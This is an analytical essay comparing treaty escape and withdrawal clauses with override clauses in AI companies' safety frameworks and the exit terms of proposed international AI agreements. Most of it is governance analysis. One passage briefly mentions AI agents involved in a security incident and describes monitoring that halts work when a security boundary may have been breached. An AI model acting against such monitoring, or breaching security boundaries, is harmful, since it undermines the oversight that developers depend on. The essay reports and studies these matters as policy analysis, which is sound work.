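Requiring governments to give something up to escape also helps show how much pressure they face. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study the same problem when each government alone knows this. Any government can claim to be desperate, but one under little pressure will not give up much to escape.

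### A worked example

Suppose a government's pain from complying is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and each escape harms its partners by 60. A government escapes when its pain exceeds the price of escaping. An escape benefits the governments as a group only when that pain exceeds 60. If the escaping government pays the price to its partners as compensation, the payment moves money between governments without changing the group's total.

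| Price | Cases in which the government escapes | Worthwhile share of those escapes | Average net gain per case, all governments together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% | −10 |
| 20 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 60 | 40% | 100% | 8 |
| 90 | 10% | 100% | 3.5 |

At a price of 60, governments escape in 40 per cent of cases. Each escape avoids an average pain of 80 and causes harm of 60, so the average net gain is 20 per escape, or 8 across all cases. At a price of 20, half the escapes do more harm than good, and their net harm cancels out the net benefit of the others, so the governments would do as well with no escape clause. At a price of 90, every escape does more good than harm, but governments also comply in the 30 per cent of cases where their pain is between 60 and 90 and escaping would have been better.

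Suppose there is also a bypass, which costs the government 70. If the clause costs 90, no government uses it, and governments take the bypass in the 30 per cent of cases where their pain exceeds 70. If the bypass also harms others by 60, and they receive the 70, the average net gain is 7.5. But a bypass may do more harm than the clause because it has no time limit or public investigation. If it harms others by 90, the average is a net loss of 1.5.

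These governments would return to the clause if the cost of using it were lowered to 60. But if the bypass cost only 30, a cost of 60 would still be too high, and the drafters would have to lower it further or make the bypass harder to use.

Trade policy followed this pattern. Rosendorff and Milner cite figures showing that American industries never averaged more than eleven safeguard petitions a year, while petitions for anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties reached an average of 92 a year in the early 1980s. Governments also used GATT's safeguard clause slightly less often after 1984 than before. The Uruguay Round then made export restraints harder to use and safeguards easier to use.

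This is good evidence that how burdensome a clause is to invoke affects how much governments use it, but weaker evidence that governments design clauses well, since they took nearly fifty years to correct this one.

### Where the model fits poorly

The model also depends on compensation and retaliation, but Helfer reports a study by the political scientist Pelc that found these came to play only a trivial role in GATT's safeguard system. Governments instead relied on what Pelc calls appeals to exception. A government justifies its departure by showing that particular circumstances exist at home, and other governments can dispute this before a tribunal.

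Pelc treats compensation and appeals to exception as alternative ways to prevent abuse. Compensation doesn't require a judge to decide how badly an industry has been harmed, but a rich country can pay it more easily than a poor one. An appeal to exception burdens an honest government less, but it depends on a reviewer who can tell whether the claim is true, and the WTO's difficulties with causation show how hard that can be.

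The model also assumes that the partners suffer a measurable loss and can withhold something of similar value. A derogation from a human rights treaty mainly harms people in the derogating state, so other governments have little to withhold and no direct loss to recover.

In arms control, the harm from an escape may exceed any penalty a state could bear. If an escape harmed others by 1,000 in the example, no pain between 0 and 100 would justify it, and the right penalty would be one that no state would accept. Rosendorff and Milner point out that a prohibitive penalty amounts to having no escape clause. The same reasoning supports allowing no derogation from some obligations, such as the ban on torture, even in an emergency.

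One explanation for the lack of temporary escape clauses in arms treaties is that leaders face fewer sudden domestic demands to break these treaties than to break trade agreements. A simpler explanation is that a state could use a temporary suspension to build weapons that it would still have afterwards.

### How often states can leave, and how often they do

Treaties provide for permanent exit much more often than for temporary escape. In a random sample of 234 agreements, Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal clauses in 70 per cent and escape clauses, in the narrow sense of temporary relief, in 19 per cent. Only 13 agreements had no escape clause, no withdrawal clause and no limited duration. These figures cover only the text of treaties, so they cannot show whether the conditions in these clauses restrain anyone.

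Withdrawal clauses also vary with the problem a treaty addresses, according to work by Koremenos and Nau that Helfer describes. Treaties have longer notice periods where each party would gain by cheating on the others, and longer lock-ins where governments want to bind themselves or their successors. The Paris Agreement's lock-in proved too short to bind governments in this way.

Helfer (2005) compared the number of withdrawals from 1945 to 2004 with 32,021 ratifications of multilateral treaties and found about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. The rate stayed roughly constant or fell slightly over the last fifty years of the period. Older treaties lost members more often. By 2004, 14 per cent of the treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949 had lost at least one member.

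Helfer's count includes routine exits, because a state that joins a revised labour convention may automatically leave the old one. It leaves out threats to withdraw and notices that states revoked before they took effect. The United States, for example, gave notice that it was leaving the Warsaw Convention on international air travel, then revoked the notice after obtaining changes to the rules on airlines' liability. The count omits this episode, although the withdrawal clause had a considerable effect.

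In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt uses a narrower definition that excludes withdrawals coordinated with other states. He counts 572 exits against 74,255 ratifications from 1945 to 2010, or about one for every 130. Although the two counts use different sources and definitions, both suggest that withdrawal is uncommon but not exceptional.

Schmidt also estimates how withdrawal affects later cooperation. He took the first exit from each treaty, 222 in all, and compared how often fellow members and non-members ratified agreements with the departing state before and after it left. The 7.9 per cent drop over seven years occurred among fellow members, with no similar effect on non-members. Exits from security and economic treaties also damaged cooperation on other subjects, but exits from human rights and environmental treaties did not. A state that leaves a climate treaty can therefore expect to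 lose less cooperation than one that leaves a trade agreement.

Withdrawal may also benefit the remaining members. Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, argues that an exit pushes them to reform the treaty, but also damages relations, which hinders negotiations elsewhere.

These estimates rest on data that end in 2010, so they may not hold for the exits of the 2020s. The *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 occasions since 1945 on which the United States withdrew support from an international agreement or organisation. The American memorandum of January 2026 alone covered 66 organisations and treaties. Other governments may react less to each exit when there are so many at once, or they may conclude that the United States is unreliable in general.

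### Do states promise more if they can escape?

In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) tested the insurance argument for escape clauses by studying anti-dumping laws, which let a country raise tariffs without leaving the WTO. Countries with such laws were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice.

A simple comparison would not prove that the laws caused this, because countries that join the WTO also become more likely to adopt anti-dumping laws, and a government that favours trade might do both for other reasons. Kucik and Reinhardt correct for these possibilities statistically, and the relationship remains. Their corrections rest on assumptions that are hard to test, but their study is still stronger evidence than how quickly states joined the Paris Agreement.

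The finding supports having some way out, but leaves open how burdensome it should be to use. It does not show that the burden should be heavy, because anti-dumping duties are the less burdensome alternative to safeguards.

Selection also makes it hard to judge a clause by how often states use it. Suppose 20 out of 100 states think they may want to leave a treaty within ten years. If the exit clause is strict, those 20 don't join, and nobody leaves. If it is lenient, all 100 join, and 20 later leave. The strict treaty has fewer withdrawals only because its clause deterred those 20 states from joining.

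Helfer sees this sorting as a possible advantage, because a strict clause keeps out states that are less serious about complying. That is useful if the treaty works well among a committed group, but it is a drawback when the treaty most needs the reluctant states to join, as a weapons ban does. Russia, which invaded Ukraine, never joined the landmine convention, so the convention's bar on leaving in wartime constrained Ukraine but not Russia.

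### Bypass as a general pattern

Governments found ways around almost every clause, usually by avoiding the condition that would have cost them most.

| Clause | Condition the government avoided | Bypass |
|---|---|---|
| GATT safeguard | Compensation and equal treatment of exporters | Export restraints |
| WTO safeguard | Proof of serious injury | Anti-dumping duties or the security exception |
| Derogation | Notice and the scrutiny that follows | Undeclared emergencies, or emergency powers in ordinary law |
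| Schengen controls | Maximum length | A threat presented as new |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Notice, and the consequences of leaving | Iran's refusal of most inspections while it remains a member |
| Landmine convention | Bar on leaving in wartime | Ukraine's suspension under general treaty law |
| Paris Agreement | Lock-in and one-year delay | Dropping climate policies before the exit takes effect |

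Argentina had nothing to bypass in 2002, because its investment treaty imposed no requirements in advance. It later reduced the cost by paying the arbitration awards against it late and at a discount.

A bypass can last for years if the people it harms cannot object, or if those who could object benefit from it, as with export restraints. Austria's border controls reached the EU's Court of Justice through a lawsuit by a fined traveller; the Commission had not sued. A treaty is harder to bypass if the people harmed can bring a case themselves.

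Stricter conditions can also make governments more inclined to bypass a clause, as Sykes warned about the WTO's tests for safeguards. Drafters who tighten a clause therefore need to check what governments would do if they could not use it.

### What each duty achieves alone

*Notice without a reviewer* gives other governments time, which helps only if they have something to offer or threaten. The Warsaw Convention's members could change the liability rules, and the United States stayed. Estonia's treaty partners could not remove the Russian threat, so six months' notice made no difference. Notice also does little for people threatened by their own government. Helfer describes a study by Neumayer, which found that autocracies violated rights more during declared emergencies, including some rights that no emergency can suspend. The study found no such increase in democracies.

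Giving reasons commits a government to very little if there is no standard for judging them. The United States justified its withdrawals of January 2026 by saying that the agreements were "contrary to the interests of the United States" (CNAS 2026). The memorandum promised to restore American sovereignty, but Zelinsky (2026) argues that leaving will reduce it. Nobody has to resolve that disagreement, because no common test applies to the reasons. In the Koblenz case, by contrast, the Schengen rules listed three requirements, and a judge could check Germany's notification against each.

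Reasons may still matter if a government has to discuss them at home first. The International Labour Organization's conventions do not require a departing state to explain itself, but the organisation often asks for an explanation. Helfer notes that governments often give one after consulting workers' and employers' representatives. People who would lose from the withdrawal can then object before it happens.

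*A time limit without a bar on renewal* only makes a government repeat its paperwork, as Austria did with its six-month border controls. The waiting period in the WTO's safeguard rules prevents this, so the EU could not simply replace its steel safeguard with another.

*Review without a timely remedy* lowers the price of escape. In the worked example, a government that thinks it has only a 50 per cent chance of having to pay 60 will treat the price as 30. It will then escape in 70 per cent of cases instead of 40 per cent, and three in seven of those escapes will be wasteful. Delay, such as the thirteen years in the Armenian case, lowers the price further for a government that expects to leave office before the ruling.

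WTO rulings have the same weakness because they apply only to the future. A requirement to repay after an adverse ruling, like the refund of provisional tariffs under the Agreement on Safeguards, would make what a country owes depend on whether its measure was lawful from the start, however long the judges took.

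## Override clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks

An AI company writes its safety framework alone, unlike governments, which negotiate treaties with one another. In the framework, the company states which safeguards it will apply when its models reach certain capabilities. For example, it might promise that once a model could help a science student make a biological weapon, it will block requests for such help and protect the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, from theft. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve such frameworks.

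An override clause lets the developer lower, skip or rewrite its own requirements. Most of these clauses concern rivals. If another company has released an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, a developer can argue that its stricter standard costs it business without making anyone much safer. The companies use the term "marginal risk" for the danger that one more model adds to what already exists.

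### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. If another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, on four conditions:

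- *Confirmation.* OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- *Overall risk.* It must judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- *Acknowledgement.* It must say publicly that it is making the change.
- *A margin over the rival.* Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

This clause resembles a trade safeguard in that an outside event triggers it and it calls for a public announcement. But OpenAI alone decides whether it has met the conditions. The clause also has no expiry date, and OpenAI does not have to restore its old requirements if the rival improves its safeguards.

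The required margin sets only a weak minimum because it depends on how strong the rival's safeguards are. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's scored 9. If a rival released a comparable model with safeguards at 4, OpenAI could lower its own to 5, provided it judged that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise. If another rival then appeared at 2, OpenAI could go down to 3.

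Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows these frameworks closely, made a broader criticism in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He found that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If he is right, OpenAI may rarely need the override, because it can meet a vague requirement with weaker measures without announcing an exception.

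In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. Its AI agents had been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised only to "evolve" the framework, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as rewriting the whole rulebook. OpenAI's announcement included no new text for the framework and did not mention the clause on rivals, so the conditions of April 2025 remained unchanged.

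OpenAI did make its practice stricter. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended automated monitoring to more of its training and testing. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the activities it covers. A company that is free to depart from its framework can therefore also do more than the framework requires, though OpenAI decided for itself when to resume training.

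### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy made a stronger promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included an override clause from its first version, in September 2023. Much like a derogation clause, it let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI, and only in consultation with governments. By version 2.2, from May 2025, the trigger was much broader. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government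 to regulate.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the pledge itself. Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

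Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, replaces the pledge with commitments that depend on what competitors do. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. The company thinks its models could reach that point as soon as early 2027. It distinguishes three situations:

- *Anthropic is ahead.* If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
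- *Every close competitor is careful.* If it has strong evidence of this, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
- *A competitor has a better safeguard.* If Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Neither commitment to delay applies if a close competitor is careless, or if Anthropic cannot tell whether one is. An escape clause in a treaty usually leaves a party bound unless it can point to circumstances that release it, whereas Anthropic must delay only if it has evidence that the conditions for delay are met. Anthropic therefore gets the benefit of the doubt, as the United States did in the 1951 hats case. It expects that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to determine which situation it is in.

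If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the policy requires approval from Anthropic's board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy itself, so it could remove the requirement for the Trust's approval without the Trust's consent.

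### The criticism, and the later revisions

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, making future coordination harder between companies and with governments. He gives the company credit for announcing the change before acting against the old promise. In a second essay, he concludes that the new policy is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at any time.

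Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepts that readers could easily mistake the policy for a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also thinks some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

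Karnofsky is right about the text, but his reply does not fully answer Mowshowitz. A treaty party that withdraws lawfully can still disappoint partners who planned around its membership. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). If so, Anthropic's promises helped it hire people, and they cannot take back their work if the company later changes its mind.

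Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February 2026 without restoring the pledge. Since April, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the reviewers need its approval. Another April revision stated that Anthropic may consider pausing even when its commitments don't require it.

The July revision made Anthropic's threshold for automated research harder to reach. Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors keep overall progress constant, reasoning that the threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration. The revision also guaranteed the fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance had received them.

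A company can also change a requirement shortly before having to meet it. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its next security standard had to stop, and eight days later it activated that standard for a new model. It explained that few employees were in a position to steal the model and that theft was not the main danger. This explanation may well be sound, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to accept it before the change took effect.

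Anthropic now puts many of its plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, as public goals that are explicitly not hard commitments. In May 2026, ten days before a security research project was due, it moved the date to the end of September. In October it retired its main alignment goal, on keeping its models' behaviour in line with their published principles. The roadmap records both changes and the reasons for them. Like Ukraine's derogation notices, these updates let outsiders see what a party has given up but give them no way to object.

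### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a comparison with rivals' models in its ordinary test for whether a risk is acceptable, so it has no separate override for rivals. When the company decides whether to release a model that people could misuse, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. The company reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, the marginal risk of its own release "is likely low".

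Google DeepMind makes a similar comparison for security. It recommends a level of protection for the weights of a dangerous model, but may accept less if the model is as well protected as others with similar capabilities, or if the company judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Once people have copied the published weights, the company cannot take them back, so using this exception could have permanent effects, as could a state's use of a treaty suspension to build weapons.

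The framework treats models that could automate AI research differently. Its factors for judging their deployment safeguards do not include what rivals have done, although the security comparison still applies.

A company that uses such a test never has to declare an exception. OpenAI would have to acknowledge publicly that it had lowered a requirement because of a rival, while Google DeepMind could reach the same result by finding that its requirement was met. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that the new governance section was thin and that the framework still depended on internal judgment.

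Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reached a danger threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If another company's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's model might not count as dangerous, and the framework would require no safeguard. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, allowed for weighing benefits in its framework of August 2025, reasoning that a model that helped attackers might still be worth releasing if it helped defenders more.

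### The clauses compared

| Feature | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | A close competitor is careless, or Anthropic cannot tell | Similar models have few safeguards or no better security |
| Notice | Public acknowledgement, with no waiting period | Risk report, normally every three to six months | None attached to the comparison |
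| Stated reasons | Information showing that its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's | Comparison with competitors, benefits and efforts to encourage regulation | None attached to the comparison |
| Reviewer | OpenAI | Board and Trust; outside reviewers in some cases | Google DeepMind |
| Time limit | None | None | None |
| Price | Reputation | Reputation | Reputation |
| Floor | Stronger safeguards than the rival's | A plan to maintain existing protections, which the board can change | An "acceptable" level of risk, as the company judges it |

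Anthropic has the most demanding internal procedure, but its outside review is limited. The company must arrange an outside review if a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive after the decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the decision.

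### Who can check a claim about a rival?

All three companies rely on their own assessment of competitors. Outsiders can check part of such an assessment, for example by trying to get a rival's chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, but they cannot easily check how well the rival protects its model's weights or monitors its own use of the model. Companies keep much of this secret.

A developer under commercial pressure may also interpret incomplete evidence in its own favour. Exporters can respond in a public investigation before a country imposes a trade safeguard, but none of the three companies promises to let a rival correct a mistaken claim about the rival's safeguards.

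Mistakes could spread from one company to the next. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards because it had misjudged a rival, Google DeepMind could then cite OpenAI's weaker safeguards as a reason to accept more risk. No clause requires the companies to restore their earlier safeguards once somebody discovers the error.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could help check a company's claim about a rival's safeguards. Anthropic has begun working with some. But an evaluator at one company sees only that company's safeguards, so checking such a claim would require evaluators at both companies, with permission to compare their findings.

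### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer can therefore change its framework before giving notice or reasons, and no official has to find the reasons adequate.

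New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits. An auditor can catch a company that ignores its own framework, but if the company has weakened the framework first, an auditor who checks compliance will apply the weaker text.

The EU goes further by requiring companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to send each update of their framework to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days, and to record what they changed and why. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the EU's AI Act still requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can demand information and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

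One gap in these rules is that a company may have one framework for the regulator and another for its wider promises. Anthropic covers California's requirements in a separate document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for California's law and the EU code, and noted that its main framework includes practices that go beyond the law. A company that dropped one of those extra promises might not have to justify the change to California, because the legally required document would stay the same.

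The other gap is that a company using an override already in its framework can argue that it is following the framework, not changing it, so the duty to publish a justification might not apply. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge an override publicly would then matter more than the statute.

### Where the comparison with treaties breaks down

Rewriting a framework resembles withdrawing from a treaty that has no notice period. Anthropic can publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal.

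A company also has no treaty partner that could punish it by ending cooperation. A rival AI company loses little when a competitor lowers its safeguards, and retaliating by lowering its own would make the public less safe. Members of the public are most at risk, but they did not negotiate the framework and generally cannot sue to enforce it.

Employees, customers and investors can still punish a company for using an override clause. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. This pressure resembles the domestic accountability that restrained the British government after 2001, but employees cannot strike down a decision as a court can.

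So far the damage to Anthropic's reputation appears bearable, and critics' objections did not prevent its stock market listing in November 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The critics were mainly concerned with AI systems that build their own successors, not with the dropped pledge alone.

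### The case for flexibility, and the reply

The companies' argument from uncertainty is strong for methods, because a framework that nobody could revise would soon require the wrong tests. Anthropic's early policy required a full round of tests every three months. The company found that this pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and extended the interval to six months. It also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for models that did not yet exist.

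But this does not justify dropping the promised result. A company can change how it tests a model and still promise not to release it until tests show it is safe enough.

The argument from competition is harder to answer. A pause by one developer may achieve little if others continue, and Google DeepMind similarly writes that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant companies adopt them. But every developer can use this argument. If five companies each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and each calls its share small, together they add about five points.

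Competition also does not explain why Anthropic had to remove the pledge. Version 2.2 already let the company lower its safeguards in response to a rival. Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause and required each exception to have an expiry date and the approval of the board and the Trust. Karnofsky could reply that a company that expects to use an exception often is more honest if it does not call the rule a commitment. That would be a fair defence of candour, but he would also be conceding that the pledge would not have held under pressure.

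Recent pauses show that companies may slow down without a binding rule. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened, so investors do not always punish caution. However, one morning's trading is weak evidence, and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking were circulating at the time.

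Amodei now wants legislation to limit the pace of AI development. The limits would bind rivals too, which would weaken the argument from competition. Among other measures, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version on itself.

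## Escape and exit terms for international AI agreements

A national law that slowed AI development would not bind companies in other countries, so governments that want a common limit need an international agreement. The arrangements that existed by November 2026 set no such limit, and a party can leave any of them with little or no delay.

### The Council of Europe's convention

In September 2024 the United States, Britain and the EU signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 35 allows a party to withdraw at any time without giving reasons (Council of Europe, 2024). Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the notice was received, so a notice received on 10 January takes effect on 1 May.

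Governments would seldom need to leave the convention, because they do not have to apply it to AI activities that protect their national security interests, provided that those activities respect international law. The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use. A government can rely on these exemptions without notifying anyone. The security exemption lacks the word "considers", so a court might well be willing to review a government's use of it, but the parties have promised only to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* calls the aim laudable but weakened by the exclusions needed to satisfy so many countries.

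Each party declares whether it will apply the convention's rules to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it may amend that declaration at any time. A government could therefore loosen its approach to companies without withdrawing from the convention.

Signing the convention does not alone bind a state to its terms. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. In June 2025 the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) put the text before EU governments so that the EU could join. The EU would count towards the five ratifications but not the three from Council of Europe members, because it is not a member.

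### The White House accord and the US–China dialogue

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four layers of control that the companies should set up: internal monitoring, an internal team to check it, an external auditor and a board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company could leave by announcing that it no longer agreed, or it could stop complying without an announcement.

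The United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that their summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Treaty law's rules on withdrawal therefore do not apply, and either government could leave by missing the next meeting. The two governments also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each country would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

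Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

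### A draft treaty with strict exit terms

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published a draft treaty that would be far harder to leave. MIRI regards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence. Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and keep every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility.

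Article XV of the draft copies the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal test, which lets a state leave if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, but extends the notice period from three months to twelve. Strangely, it omits the requirement that the state say what those events were, which an honest government could easily meet.

During the twelve months, the withdrawing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Other members would supervise this and certify that the state could no longer train or deploy dangerous systems. The article does not mention deleting model weights, which are easy to copy and hide. The state's researchers would also keep their knowledge.

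| Arrangement | Notice | Reasons | Chips, models and inspections after exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Three to four months | None | No terms |
| White House accord | None | None | No terms |
| US–China dialogue | None | None | No terms |
| MIRI draft | Twelve months | The state must decide that extraordinary events have occurred, but need not describe them | Large clusters gone; no dangerous models; no stated right of inspection, but members may use intelligence and, as a last resort, force |

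These terms would restrain small states more than the two leading ones. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which acts by consensus. If one of them were leaving, the other could still help supervise the removal of its chips, but the leaving state could veto a surprise inspection or a finding that it had broken the agreement.

### How much AI can change during a notice period

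METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. If that length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*n*/*d*) during a notice period of *n* months.

Estimates of the doubling time *d* vary. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives 4.2 months for the tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives roughly four months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives 89 days since 2024 but about 196 days since 2019.

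| Doubling time | Growth in three months | In six months | In twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.0-fold | 4.1-fold | 17-fold |
| Four months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 196 days | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |

METR considers its measurements of task length unreliable above sixteen hours, a level the best models had reached by spring 2026, so the current rate is uncertain. An eightfold increase in task length also does not mean eight times the danger. The rate also reflects open competition, with more chips and better methods every year, and a secret project under a treaty would probably advance more slowly.

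The rate of progress matters most to a state that wants to leave because a rival is cheating. If the state complies for the full twelve months of notice while the length of tasks the rival's systems can handle doubles every four months, those systems will end up handling tasks eight times as long as when notice was given. The state would be tempted to stop complying on the day it gives notice, as the United States did when it suspended the INF Treaty in 2019. A long notice period therefore works only if the agreement also provides a quick way to respond to cheating.

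### Why breakout time matters more

Breakout time is how long a state needs to build a dangerous system once it stops complying. If the state complies until its withdrawal takes effect, the other parties have the notice period plus the breakout time to respond. If it stops complying on the day it gives notice, they have only the breakout time.

Suppose the notice period is twelve months and the breakout time is three months. The other parties have fifteen months to respond if the withdrawing state complies through the notice period, and three if it doesn't. If the notice period is three months and the breakout time is ten years, they have at least ten years in either case.

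Breakout time depends heavily on how many chips the state still has. At half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the draft's limit, would take:

| H100 chips available | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 16 | About 4,000 years |
| 10,000 | About 6.4 years |
| 100,000 | About 7.7 months |
| 1,000,000 | About 23 days |

Nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be, and the table leaves out preparation and failed attempts. Better methods would shorten these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, 100,000 chips could reach the same capability in 26 days instead of 234, which is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. If a state already had a dangerous model and only needed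 to run it, its breakout time could be close to zero.

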